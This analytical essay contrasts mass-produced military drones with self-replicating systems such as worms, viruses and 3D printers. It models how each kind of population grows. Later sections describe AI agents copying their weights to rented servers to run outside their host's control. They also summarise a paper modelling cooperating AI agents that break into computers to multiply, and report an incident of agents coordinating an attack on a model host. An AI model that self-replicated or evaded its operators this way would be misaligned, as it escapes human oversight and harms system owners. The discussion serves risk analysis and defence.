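# Mass-produced and self-replicating weapons: how devices and software multiply, and what it means for war

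## Making many devices and making devices that copy themselves

Weapons can grow in number in two ways. In mass production, a factory and its supply chain make many units, such as rifles, shells, missiles or drones, but the units do not add to the factory's capacity. In self-replication, a system makes a working copy of itself, and that copy can make further copies. Bacteria, viruses and some computer programs multiply this way, and since the 1940s mathematicians and engineers have asked whether machines could do the same. The difference matters in war because it changes what an opponent has to attack. An opponent can stop a drone fleet from growing by bombing the factory or cutting off its supply of motors and chips. A self-replicating population has no such factory, and any surviving member with enough material around it may start the growth again.

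A unit is one working device, organism or running program. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), a NASA study that includes a design for a self-copying factory on the Moon, similarly defines a "unit machine" as the smallest working system that performs a desired function and cannot be divided further without losing that function. The unit in a drone fleet is therefore a single drone, while the unit in the NASA design is the entire factory, because the machinery that refines soil, makes parts and assembles them reproduces only as a whole.

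A replicating population starts from a seed, which is its first unit or set of equipment. In the NASA plan, the seed is a 100-ton factory that a spacecraft delivers to the Moon. The population then depends on environmental materials, which are the matter, energy, machines or computing power that a replicator takes from its surroundings rather than from a supplier. The lunar factory would use mostly soil, while a computer worm, a program that spreads between computers without a user's help, uses other people's computers.

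An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Zachary Kallenborn, in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, calls a weapon fully autonomous only if it both chooses its own targets and moves by itself, which excludes a fixed gun turret. Both definitions concern what a weapon does after activation, not how it is made, so a drone that picks its own targets may be unable to build another drone, and a computer worm can copy itself thousands of times without attacking anything.

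The study of self-copying machines and the debate about autonomous weapons developed separately. The study of self-copying machines goes back to John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who lectured on self-reproducing automata in 1948 and 1949. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* describes his puzzle. Factories are more complicated than the objects they make, so complexity seems to fall at every step, yet living things reproduce without this loss. He looked for a threshold of complexity above which a machine could reproduce without outside control. His answer was a machine that builds a copy of itself from a stored description and passes a copy of that description to the new machine. NASA's team took up the idea in 1980 as a way to industrialise the Moon.

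The debate on autonomous weapons has grown since about 2015, and where it deals with numbers, the concern is how many weapons can be manufactured. In 2017 the AI researcher Stuart Russell showed a short film, *Slaughterbots*, at a United Nations meeting on conventional weapons to argue that weapons that need no operators can kill on any scale a buyer can afford. As Kallenborn describes it, a fictional manufacturer in the film claims that $25 million worth of its drones could wipe out half a city.

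### Three questions

Mass production and self-replication differ in what builds the devices, where the parts and energy come from, and whether each copy can make further copies.

Freitas and Gilbreath distinguish production from replication. In production, a machine turns useful input into useful output and remains unchanged. In replication, a machine completely manufactures a physical copy of itself. A drone plant produces drones, but it would replicate only if it built another drone plant.

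Who can interfere with production depends on where the parts and energy come from. A supplier can go bankrupt, run short or obey an embargo. A device that copied itself using soil and sunlight would have no supplier to put under pressure, and the owner of an infected computer may not know that he is supplying anything.

Growth can compound only if the copies can also make copies. *Theoretical Background*, the part of the NASA study that reviews von Neumann's work, describes a hypothetical general-purpose constructor that makes many "sterile" machines, which cannot reproduce. However many it makes, the rate of production depends on that one constructor. But if the constructor duplicates itself even once and gives the duplicate instructions for making more, the process can become "explosive".

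How good the copy must be depends on the definition. *RepRap*, which describes a 3D printer that prints some of its own parts, distinguishes replication from the looser "self-reproduction", in which a machine makes an approximate copy that may contain significant errors. By its definitions, all living organisms are self-reproducers, and replicators are a subset of self-reproducers. For counting weapons, a working copy is enough, provided that it can also copy itself. Von Neumann also required that a self-reproducing machine be able to pass on mutations, in order to exclude crystals, which make more of themselves in a trivial way (*From Idea to Reality*). That condition made sense for someone interested in evolution, but a weapon can become very numerous without evolving.

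### What the Pentagon meant by Replicator

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy secretary of defense, announced an initiative called Replicator. The name can mislead, because the initiative was meant to field many devices, not devices that copy themselves. According to Breaking Defense's *'Replicator' revealed* (2023), its goal was to give US forces "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within two years, to counter China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. The systems were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that a commander can accept losing them.

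Hicks gave the name Replicator two meanings. One was ordinary production in quantity. The other, according to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023), was to repeat the method: once officials had learned how to take one kind of system from prototype to mass delivery, they could do the same with the next. Neither meaning involves a machine that copies itself. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative to Accelerate* (2023), a release from the Pentagon office that led the work, likewise describes a process for getting new equipment to troops faster. In May 2024 the Pentagon announced the first batch of contracts, which covered uncrewed boats, aerial drones and defences against drones. Companies build these systems from parts that other companies supply, and no finished drone can make another. Replicator therefore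 counts as mass production on all three questions, and its results depended on contracts and factory output.

### Hard cases

Other cases divide the three questions between them.

| Case | Who does the building | Where parts and energy come from | Can the copy copy again? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone factory | Workers and machines in the plant | Suppliers and the power grid | No | Mass production |
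| 3D printer that prints some of its own parts | The printer makes some parts; a person assembles them | Shops, electronics makers, mains power | Only with a person's work each time | Partial self-manufacture |
| Robot that assembles robots from supplied modules | The robot | A factory that makes the modules | Yes, while modules last | Self-replication in form, with growth tied to a factory |
| Computer worm | The infected computer, on the worm's instructions | Computers that belong to others | Yes | Self-replication |
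| Virus that needs a host cell | The host cell, on the virus's instructions | The host cell | Yes, in the next suitable cell | Self-replication |
| AI agent that starts another instance on a rented server | The agent gives the commands; the server runs them | A hosting company, for payment | Only if the copy gets the model, the access and the money | Depends on what the agent passes on |

The printer is the best documented of the machine cases. The Engineer's *Machine copies itself* reported that the first RepRap printed a set of most of its own printed parts, which Vik Olliver, a team member in Auckland, put together. RepRap's website gives a figure of 70%, apparently for the share of its parts that the machine prints, and says that even future versions able to make their own circuitry would not make the electronic chips. Any such percentage depends on what counts as a raw material. The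 engineers ask whether that means an etched circuit board, a plain copper-clad board, or copper, glass and epoxy resin, and the percentage for the same printer varies greatly with the answer.

Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011), in *RepRap*, estimated that about 4,500 RepRap printers existed after two and a half years. That number reflects how many people wanted a cheap printer and were willing to build one, rather than how fast the machines could breed. Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016), a commentary by an early builder, says that only a tiny share of owners print printers for others, and that factory-made commercial descendants of the design cost much less. The same device could be made by printing parts on an existing machine or by mass production, and mass production prevailed because it was cheaper.

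A robot that assembles copies of itself from modules meets the bare definition of self-replication. In 2003 researchers demonstrated a Lego robot that followed a fixed track and put together a copy of itself from four ready-made components. Von Neumann had recognized that replication becomes trivial if the parts are complicated enough. Freitas and Gilbreath give the extreme example of a row of industrial robots, each complete except for one fuse. The first robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts up and can do the same for the next. There are now two working robots instead of one, so in some sense the first has reproduced, but almost all of the work went into building the dormant robots. An army with such machines would still have only as many robots as its factory had delivered, and an enemy would still target the factory.

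A virus also relies on outside machinery to make its copies. Freitas and Gilbreath make this comparison using a bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria. Only its DNA enters the bacterium, where the cell's machinery reads it and makes new virus particles. The virus builds nothing, and neither does a drone, but each new virus particle carries the instructions into another cell and starts the process there. A drone that leaves the factory carries no blueprint to a second factory and could not start production there. The virus also differs from the fuse-inserting robot, since nobody has to manufacture bacteria and line them up. So "who does the building" has to be read slightly generously, to allow a replicator to borrow machinery if it brings the instructions and starts the work.

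Webster and Malcolm, two computer scientists at the University of Liverpool, classify reproducers by whether they contain a description of themselves and whether they contain the machinery to act on it. They apply the scheme to computer viruses as well as natural cases. A bacteriophage has the description but lacks the machinery. The same is true of a computer worm, which consists of instructions and needs a computer to carry them out.

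The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) explains that the biologist Richard Dawkins used a much wider definition, calling a replicator "anything in the universe of which copies are made". Any mass-produced drone would qualify. The definition suits an argument about genes, which copy themselves only with the help of elaborate molecular machinery, but it doesn't distinguish weapons that copy themselves from weapons that factories make in large numbers.

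An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks, often by giving commands to other software. It is the least settled case because it can start another instance in two different ways. It may request a second session from the company that hosts its model. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, then stay where they were, and the company can end both sessions at once. This is close to plugging in a fuse. Alternatively, the agent may copy the weights and the surrounding program to a server it has rented elsewhere. The new instance can then run without the original host, which makes it much closer to the worm. It still depends on a supplier, since someone must pay the rent and the hosting company can refuse service. The copy can go on to copy itself only if it also receives the weights, the login details and a way to pay for the next server.

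### Dependence on the surroundings

Every replicator starts from existing parts or materials, and replicators differ in how ordered those inputs are. Freitas and Gilbreath therefore treat reproduction as a continuum. It runs from the robots that need only a fuse to a machine they imagine could copy itself from a hot gas of mixed atoms, given enough energy, because its instructions would specify everything down to the atom.

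They suggest measuring a replicator's place on this scale by the length of the shortest program that can carry out the copying. A machine in von Neumann's grid-like mathematical world, where every part is already in place, might need about a million bits. They estimate the human genome at about ten billion bits and put an upper limit of roughly a trillion bits on the program for a lunar factory that starts from soil. A list of every atom in a 100-kilogram human body would run to about 10²⁸ bits if the atoms were in random order. The genome can be so much shorter because people, too, are assisted replicators, which rely on the Earth for food, air and other living things.

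The scale measures how much a replicator must bring with it, which is an imperfect guide to how far it can spread. A bacteriophage brings very little but still multiplies wherever it finds suitable bacteria. For a weapon, it matters more how much of the necessary material is within reach and whether anyone can withhold it. The fuse-inserting robots stop at the end of their row, while a worm can continue until it runs out of vulnerable computers.

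## How numbers grow in a factory and in a population that copies itself

A factory with a fixed output adds the same number of drones each month whether its customers already own ten or ten million. In symbols, the total after a time t is

N = rt

where N is the number of units and r is the rate of output. Faster growth requires a bigger factory or a second one.

In a population that copies itself, every new unit raises the rate of growth. OpenStax's *Population Growth and Regulation*, a chapter of a biology textbook, gives the example of 1,000 bacteria in a flask with plenty of nutrients. If each divides once an hour, there are 2,000 after an hour, 4,000 after two and more than 16 billion after a day. The formula is

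N = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

where N₀ is the starting number, or seed, and T is the doubling time, which is how long the population takes to become twice as large. The exponent t/T counts the doublings. The same law appears in *Cancer cell population growth kinetics at low densities* as N = N₀e^(gt), where g is the rate at which each existing unit adds new ones. The two forms agree if g is 0.693 divided by T.

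### From ten units to a million

Ten replicators must double 16.6 times to become a million. That takes 16.6 years if they double every year and about 116 days if they double every week. A factory system that makes 10 million units a year is faster than either, because it makes a million in 36.5 days. The replicators would have to double about every 2.2 days to match it.

Given enough time, exponential growth overtakes any constant output. A population that starts at 10 and doubles every T years overtakes the total output of a factory making 10 million units a year when 10 × 2^(t/T) = 10 million × t, where t is the time in years.

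| Doubling time | Ten units become a million after | Ten units overtake the factories after | Total on each side at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 16.6 years | 24.5 years | 245 million |
| One month | 16.6 months | 20.7 months | 17 million |
| One week | 116 days | 18.4 weeks | 3.5 million |
| One day | 16.6 days | 15.4 days | 420,000 |

Few wars last 24 years, so replicators that double once a year would matter less than an ordinary arms industry of this size. Replicators that double every week would overtake the same industry in just over four months, and some computer worms have doubled far faster than that. The initial number of units matters much less than the doubling time. Starting with 100 units instead of ten saves 3.3 doublings, or 23 days at the weekly rate.

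Real factories also expand, as Ukraine's drone makers have done during the war. If the factory system doubled its capacity every year, ten replicators with a one-year doubling time would never catch up, because both totals would grow at the same pace and the factories would be more than a million times ahead. It is therefore hard to judge the danger of a weapon that multiplies exponentially without knowing its doubling time.

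### Ceilings and losses

Exponential growth lasts only while supplies do. Ecologists call the largest population that an environment can sustain its carrying capacity, written K. Stratton (2012), in *Wildebeest in the Serengeti*, explains its effect with a thought experiment. Divide a habitat into K places, each of which can support one animal. When N animals have settled, the share of places still free is 1 − N/K, and growth slows in proportion:

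dN/dt = gN(1 − N/K)

The left side is the number of units added per unit of time. While N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. When N reaches K, the bracket is zero and growth stops. Solving the equation gives the S-shaped logistic curve:

N(t) = K N₀ / [N₀ + (K − N₀)e^(−gt)]

The population grows fastest when it reaches half of K. For a computer worm, each vulnerable computer is literally one of Stratton's places.

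Suppose ten replicators double every week at first, and there are only two million places for them. They reach a million after 123 days, only a week later than they would without a ceiling, so an observer of the first half of the outbreak would see little sign of a limit. But the ceiling prevents the replicators from overtaking the factories in the long run, because the factories' total passes two million on day 73 and keeps growing.

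The limit on a population's size can also change. Stratton describes how the Serengeti wildebeest recovered after a vaccination campaign in cattle eliminated rinderpest, a viral disease. The herd grew from about 200,000 to over a million and levelled off around 1.2 million from about 1975. The logistic curve roughly fits this history, but the herd grew faster than the curve in the wet years from 1972 to 1977 and fell below a million after a severe drought in 1994. Similarly, the number of computers a worm can infect falls when owners repair their machines and rises when they connect new vulnerable ones.

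Losses change the growth rate itself. If each unit adds b new units per week on average and the population loses a fraction m of its members, then

dN/dt = (b − m)N

and the population grows only if b is larger than m. Suppose that an opponent destroys a quarter of a weekly-doubling population at the end of each week. The population then grows by half each week instead of doubling, and ten units take 28 weeks to become a million. If the opponent destroys half each week, the population stays level, and if he destroys more than half, it dies out. A single strike accomplishes much less. Destroying 99.9% of the population sets it back by ten doublings, which is ten weeks, unless the opponent also finds the survivors.

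Losses affect a factory-made stock differently, because they do not reduce the factory's output. The equation becomes dN/dt = r − mN, and the stock settles at r/m, where output equals losses. If drones last a month on average, factories that make 10 million a year can keep about 833,000 in service, however long the factories run.

### How cooperation can create a minimum population

In the equations so far, a population that can grow at all can, on average, grow from any starting number. But individuals of some species do better in larger populations, which ecologists call an Allee effect. In 1932 Allee and Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. If the effect is strong, a population below a critical size shrinks. *Stochastic models of population extinction* (2010) lists some reasons why small populations fare badly, including inbreeding, difficulty finding mates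 and greater vulnerability to predators.

*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, October 2026) applied this idea to AI agents that break into computers and use them to run more agents. Crawley and Tanaka, of Harvard and NTT Research, had in mind the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents shared discoveries on a message board and coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A unit in their model is an active AI system that can help add others, which excludes copied weights on an idle disk. Existing agents that join the group are included, so the population can grow by recruitment as well as by self-replication.

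They begin with agents that work alone. In each interval of length τ, every agent makes one attempt to add units and succeeds with probability q. A success adds κ units on average. Over the same interval the population loses a fraction μ of its members, for instance because a hosting company shuts them down or their computing budget runs out. A population of N agents thus expects κqN additions and μN losses:

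τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

The population grows if q is greater than μ/κ, the loss rate divided by the copies gained per success. Crawley and Tanaka call this ratio the critical success probability. If the population loses 20% of its members per interval and each success adds one agent, more than 20% of attempts must succeed for it to grow. The population's size doesn't affect whether it grows, because additions and losses are both proportional to size. If agents succeed only 10% of the time, the population will decline whether it has ten members or ten thousand.

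In the next version of the model, the agents cooperate. The whole population makes one joint attempt per interval, and if it succeeds, each member can add κ units. The critical probability is still μ/κ, but the chance of success, p(N), rises with the population size N because the agents can try different routes and share what they find. A large group may therefore exceed the critical probability even if a small group of the same agents falls short of it.

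To put numbers on p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Going one step deeper multiplies the number of paths to check, so the work grows exponentially with depth. They assume that each extra bit of depth solves a constant fraction of the cases that are still failing, and that N agents do N times as much useful work as one. It follows that the chance of failure falls as a power of the group's size:

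1 − p(N) = (1 − p_ref) × (N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here N_ref is the size of a group that someone has tested, p_ref is its success rate, and β, the "collaboration gain", measures how much extra members help. The critical population is the size at which p(N) equals the critical probability p_crit:

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

In one worked example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that they succeed 10% of the time, while growth requires 20%. With β at 0.035, cooperation helps only slightly, and doubling the group to 32 raises the success rate to about 12%. The rate reaches 20% at about 463 agents, so 500 of these agents would be expected to multiply, even though 16 would dwindle.

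Crawley and Tanaka conclude that a safety test on a small group cannot show that a large one is safe, and they propose that laboratories increase populations gradually and measure how success changes with size. OpenAI had about 10,000 agents working at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, but its published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16.

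Small changes in β move the threshold a long way, so 463 should not be read as an estimate for real systems. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to OpenAI's results on SEC-Bench Pro, a test of whether agents can exploit known software flaws, and got values between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With the other numbers unchanged, those values give thresholds from about 1,780 agents down to about 88. Each fit rests on only three group sizes, and the agents were not asked to set up further agents.

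The same sensitivity can help a defender. If faster shutdowns raised the loss rate enough to lift the critical probability from 20% to 30%, the threshold in the example would rise from 463 to about 21,000.

### When the model's assumptions fail

The model has no ceiling. Because κ is constant, the population never runs short of computers, stolen credentials or agents to recruit, and once past the threshold it grows indefinitely. In practice κ would fall as the easy targets ran out, which would raise μ/κ until growth stopped. The population would then have both a minimum and a maximum size. *Allee Effect and Oncolytic Virotherapy*, which deals with tumours, gives the equation that researchers most often use for this combination:

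dN/dt = gN(1 − N/K)(N/K − A/K)

where A is the lower threshold. Growth is positive only between A and K.

The model also assumes that every member can add κ units after a joint success. That is plausible if one stolen credential opens a large cloud account where all the agents can start copies. If a success instead yields one server with room for a fixed number of agents, additions no longer rise in proportion to the population, while losses still do. The population would then level off even if every attempt succeeded.

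A constant loss rate is also doubtful, because thousands of agents generate more traffic and more complaints than a dozen, so defenders may find and remove a larger share of them. Crawley and Tanaka suggest letting μ vary with population size. If μ rose quickly enough, detection would halt growth long before hardware became scarce. The loss rate could also fall if the agents spread faster than defenders could respond, which would make growth harder to stop than the model implies.

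Cooperation may also be less useful than the main version of the model has it. Crawley and Tanaka work through several alternatives with the other numbers of their example unchanged:

- If useful work rises more slowly than the number of agents (as N to the power 0.72), the threshold moves from 463 to about 1,714.
- If a shared bottleneck, such as one program that checks everyone's results, makes useful work level off, the threshold is about 550. With β below about 0.026, however, populations of every size decline.
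- If crowding makes large groups do less useful work than medium ones, the population grows only between about 761 and 2,610 agents.

Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* gives some reason to take the bottleneck case seriously. He argues that the gains from running more agents in parallel on hard problems often diminish very quickly and may stop, though he admits that the experimental data are thin. But he asks whether agents can make conceptual breakthroughs, and breaking into computers may be easier to divide among many workers. Diminishing returns alone would not remove the threshold, since Crawley and Tanaka's formula already includes them. Growth becomes impossible at any size only if the gains stop before the group reaches the critical probability.

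The equations describe averages, but chance matters a great deal near a threshold. Suppose that a joint success adds one agent per member and that 20% of the population disappears in each interval. At 463 agents, an attempt succeeds one time in five and the population grows by 80%, while the other four times it shrinks by 20%. The average change is zero, but one success and four failures would leave only about 340 agents, and a smaller group is less likely to succeed next time. Most populations that start at the calculated threshold would therefore die out, and a population would need to be considerably larger for growth to be likely.

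## Mass-produced armed drones: what they require and how many exist

President Volodymyr Zelensky said in Kyiv on 15 July 2026 that Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year, and Interfax-Ukraine's *Zelenskyy* quotes him as adding "and there will be 20". Most of the drones are probably first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using live video from an on-board camera and usually crashes into the target. Their number depends on whether Ukraine can keep paying for parts, finding crews and replacing losses.

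### What a drone force requires

A mass-produced armed drone has to be cheap enough to lose. *Game of drones* (2025), a commentary from the Polish research institute OSW, says drones spread through Ukraine's army because they are cheap and easy to produce, and that Kyiv hopes they can offset Russia's superiority in artillery. United24 Media's *Ukraine just put AI into its FPV drones and they're already winning* prices one FPV model, which can steer itself in the last part of its flight, at $448. Ten million of those would cost about $4.5 billion, though Ukraine also makes larger drones that cost more. Roblin's *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026) reports that American companies are now approaching Ukrainian and Russian prices.

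Even at these prices, Ukraine is short of money. In June 2026 its deputy defence minister, Mstyslav Banik, told NATO's Parliamentary Assembly that Ukrainian industry could eventually make up to 20 million drones a year, and asked partners for more funding, according to Finance.ua's *Украина будет производить 20 млн дронов в год*. If he is right, the number of drones Ukraine builds depends heavily on its partners' funding.

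China also has a large influence on drone production because it makes the motors, batteries and chips. Roblin writes that Ukraine and Russia each year build many millions of drones from cheap, mass-produced Chinese components, so Beijing could in principle slow either country by restricting exports. Russia may also get more direct help. Oleh Aleksandrov, of Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, said in 2025 that Russia was catching up in drone production because it had more money, factories far from the front and especially Chinese assistance (*Russia may deploy up to 9 million drones in 2026*, 2026). China has announced no comparable total for the armed drones it makes for itself, but buyers who can't use its parts have trouble replacing them. US law bars the American military from using Chinese drone components, and Roblin describes a nearly industry-wide shortage of permitted sensors,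 motors, batteries, chips, speed controllers and navigation systems.

Assembly seems to be less of a constraint. Ukraine had seven drone companies in 2022 and now has around 500 firms making drones and related software, according to United24 Media's *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets*. One of them, General Cherry, makes more than 100,000 drones a month, according to the defence outlet Militarnyi, cited in Dagens' *Zelensky*. That would be about 12% of the national total that Zelensky claims. Having so many producers also makes the industry harder to bomb, since an attacker has to find hundreds of sites. The imported parts they all need are a more concentrated weakness.

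Attack drones also need explosives, so their production depends on the munitions industry. 24tv.ua's *Россия может применить против Украины 20 миллионов дронов в 2027 году* (2026) reports that the European Union is scheduling €14.4 billion for Ukraine to buy both drones and ammunition, with payments due to start in January 2027.

An ordinary FPV drone also needs a skilled pilot and an unbroken radio link, and both armies jam radio links. Jamming has caused thousands of drones to crash, according to The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*, which relays reporting by Reuters. One remedy is a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone and carries the signal. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reports that cable-guided models now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The Hornet, a medium-range drone, uses a Starlink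 satellite terminal instead, so its operators depend on the American company SpaceX. Steep dives can also turn the antenna away from the satellite and break the connection, according to Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, a Bulgarian report based on a Business Insider interview. A third remedy is software that takes over when the link fails.

Small drones have short ranges, so someone also has to carry them close to distant targets. In the Pentagon's first competition for cheap attack drones, held in early 2026, only 24% of the drones flew 10 km. In the second, all 11 models that the organisers tested at long distance reached 15 km, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones in trucks to sites near Russian air bases and, by its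 own account, hit 41 aircraft.

The last requirement is replacing losses, which consumes most of the output. *The Decoder*'s "Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots" summarises research by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which found that ordinary FPV drones hit their targets 10 to 20% of the time, so crews used eight or nine per target. Software that steers the final approach raised the hit rate to 70 to 80%, and one or two drones were then often enough. If all 10 million of a year's drones were attack drones, they would cover about 1.2 million targets at eight or nine per target, and at least 5 million at one or two. A guidance module that costs $50 to $100 may therefore help an army as much as having several times as many factories. However, CSIS relied on interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, and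 manufacturers have an interest in reporting high hit rates.

Such losses also keep the stock small. If the average drone survives for a week after delivery, deliveries of 10 million a year maintain a stock of only about 192,000.

### Ukrainian and Russian numbers

Zelensky's 10 million may be the current pace of production rather than the output of a completed year. In June, a month before his speech, he gave the same number as the total Ukraine would reach by the end of 2026 (Костенко, 2026, *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів, але можемо подвоїти цю кількість*). Ukraine made around two million drones in 2024, according to The Decoder's summary. If both numbers are right, output has doubled about every ten months, which is very fast for an arms industry.

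Other Ukrainian statements are hard to reconcile. Yegor Firsov, a serviceman and former member of parliament, said Ukraine plans to make 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026. That could fit within Zelensky's total of 10 million, but UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) adds that Ukraine makes even more bombers and interceptors (drones that attack other drones). Taken literally, that would put the total above 16 million. Either the 10 million leaves out some types or the remark is wrong.

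On 11 October 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry said that its procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, and that deliveries had risen almost 3.7 times. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reported this as a jump in production, but the ministry was counting deliveries, and 3.7 times as many is a rise of 270%. Deliveries to one agency can grow faster than national production if the agency takes over purchases that others used to make. The ministry's statement supports the claim of rapid growth but doesn't confirm the 10 million figure, because it gave only ratios.

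The highest figures for Russia come from Ukraine. In November 2026 Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defence commissioner, said that Russia could use around 20 million drones against Ukraine in 2027. Fakti.bg notes that he was relaying a Ukrainian forecast, which also puts Russia's use in 2026 at around 10 million. Kubilius was presenting a proposal for up to €25 billion in additional defence funding for Ukraine, and he argued that Ukraine must match Russia's number of drones. A high forecast helped his case, but it could still be accurate.

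Earlier estimates for 2026 were somewhat lower. Kubilius had said at another event that Russia was ready to deploy 7 to 9 million drones. Oleksandr Syrskyi, a Ukrainian general, said Russia planned to make about 7.3 million FPV drones, not counting other types. The estimates roughly agree, but they may all rest on the same Ukrainian intelligence, in which case their agreement adds little evidence that they are accurate.

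Drone production figures can differ a hundredfold depending on which drones are counted. In 2025 Aleksandrov mentioned a Russian plan to raise production to 190 drones a day, or about 69,000 a year. That is less than 1% of Syrskyi's figure for the following year. Aleksandrov was presumably talking about large long-range drones, which cost far more than FPV models and can reach cities hundreds of kilometres away.

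### What the United States promised and delivered

The Pentagon promised that its Replicator initiative would deliver "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems by August 2025. It did not publish a full count when the deadline passed, and press reports at the time put deliveries in the hundreds. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group then took over the initiative, and in July 2026 the group became part of a larger Pentagon office for unmanned systems.

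The Pentagon announced that office's first big delivery figure on 4 November 2026, saying it had sent US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, more than 25,000 drone and counter-drone systems during the year. Only about 1,300 of these were attack drones, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*. More than 24,000 were defences against drones, and over 100 were uncrewed boats and submarines.

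The main American effort to buy attack drones in quantity is now the Drone Dominance Program. It aims to acquire more than 200,000 drones by 2027, a number Ukraine makes in about a week at the rate Zelensky claims. The program holds a series of competitions called Gauntlets, in which soldiers fly the companies' drones and the Pentagon orders from the winners.

Deliveries from the first Gauntlet were late. The 11 winning companies were supposed to deliver half their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. Roblin checked the programme's public tracker on 25 August, more than five months after the competition, and found that 13,440 of the 22,320 drones on order had arrived. Three companies had delivered their full orders. One of them, Neros, had specialised early in mass-producing FPV drones and earned an order for 2,000 more. Another was Ukrainian Defense Drones,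 the American arm of a Ukrainian manufacturer. All 2,000 of its drones were still awaiting inspection, so the military had not yet accepted them.

Harper puts the first order higher, at about 30,000 drones. The tracker may leave out the extra Neros drones and a further 1,320 that the Pentagon ordered from the Ukrainian manufacturer, but together these would account for less than half of the difference.

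Roblin blames the delays on the shortage of permitted parts rather than a lack of effort or money. The Pentagon knew about the shortage and designed the contracts to create enough demand for American suppliers to expand. It now plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of the second Gauntlet, which officials describe as cheaper and more closely tied to American suppliers. If these drones arrive on schedule, they will be better evidence of a supply chain without China than the first order was.

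The comparison with Ukraine is somewhat unfair to the United States, because Ukraine can use Chinese parts, has been at war since 2022 and counts many kinds of drone in its total. Still, the American record shows how long a wealthy country may need to replace a foreign supplier of cheap components.

### Drones in the air at the same time

Ukraine's claimed output of ten million drones a year is about 27,000 a day, and crews along a long front use them in many separate attacks. To launch thousands together, an army would first have to save them up. If it set aside a tenth of that output, it would have about 82,000 after a month, but it would still need vehicles to move them, places to launch them and a way to guide them. Ordinary FPV drones each need their own pilot and a clear radio channel while in flight.

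A military drone swarm is meant to remove the need for a separate pilot for each drone. The drones share information and divide tasks, while a person commands the group. The Institute for the Study of War's 2025 assessment, *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet*, says that swarms rely largely on AI to communicate, choose targets and assign tasks. Militaries are still experimenting with small swarms. According to Dstl, the UK defence ministry's research laboratory, the British Army's test swarm has eight aircraft and had completed eight weeks of experiments by September 2026.

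Hundreds of long-range drones can take off on the same night without forming a swarm, because they can follow separate routes that planners set in advance and exchange no information. Whether drones could amount to weapons of mass destruction depends mostly on how many can attack together and how many people such an attack requires, and annual production figures do not measure either.

### Drones that find their own targets

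Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, claimed that drones carry out over 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026). *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (Kyiv Independent, 2026) attributes around 80% of casualties to small drones. Drones dominate the fighting by both measures, but human pilots can fly all of them.

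Probably only a very small share of the drones in Ukraine count as autonomous weapons. CSIS found that systems able to find, select and engage targets independently did not exist on the Ukrainian battlefield, though much of its evidence dates from 2024. More recent accounts support this finding. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons from combat for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider in 2026 that many drones use "target lock". The pilot chooses a target on the screen, and the software steers the drone towards it in the last part of the flight, even if the connection fails.

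The spread of fibre-optic cables is indirect evidence for the same conclusion. A cable keeps a person in contact with the drone but limits where it can fly. The National Guard would have little reason to accept that limit on 70% of its drones if they could find targets reliably by themselves.

Ukraine has not published what share of its drones have even target lock. In 2024 its forces bought 10,000 drones with some AI enhancement, 0.5% of that year's production. The share has almost certainly grown since. Germany alone is paying for 50,000 FPV drones that can track moving targets at the end of their flight. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Smart weapons* says that more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI-enabled drones and that military units use over 70 different systems with AI or computer vision. These figures don't show how many such drones exist, because a single model may exist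 in dozens or in tens of thousands.

The most recent official figure comes from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, which reported in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of the year (*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*). It said that a human still makes the decision to strike. The ministry did not give the starting number, so the increase does not show what share of successful strikes now use AI guidance. If the total number of successful strikes has stayed the same, a share of one in 200 in January would now be one in 20, and a share of one in 20 would now be half.

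The same announcement described a trial of target-lock systems from seven companies. According to *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. A company passed if its drone hit the vehicle twice in three attempts, and six of the seven did. The trial shows that several manufacturers can make the technology work, but three attempts are too few to measure reliability well, since a drone that hits half the time would have a 50% chance of passing.

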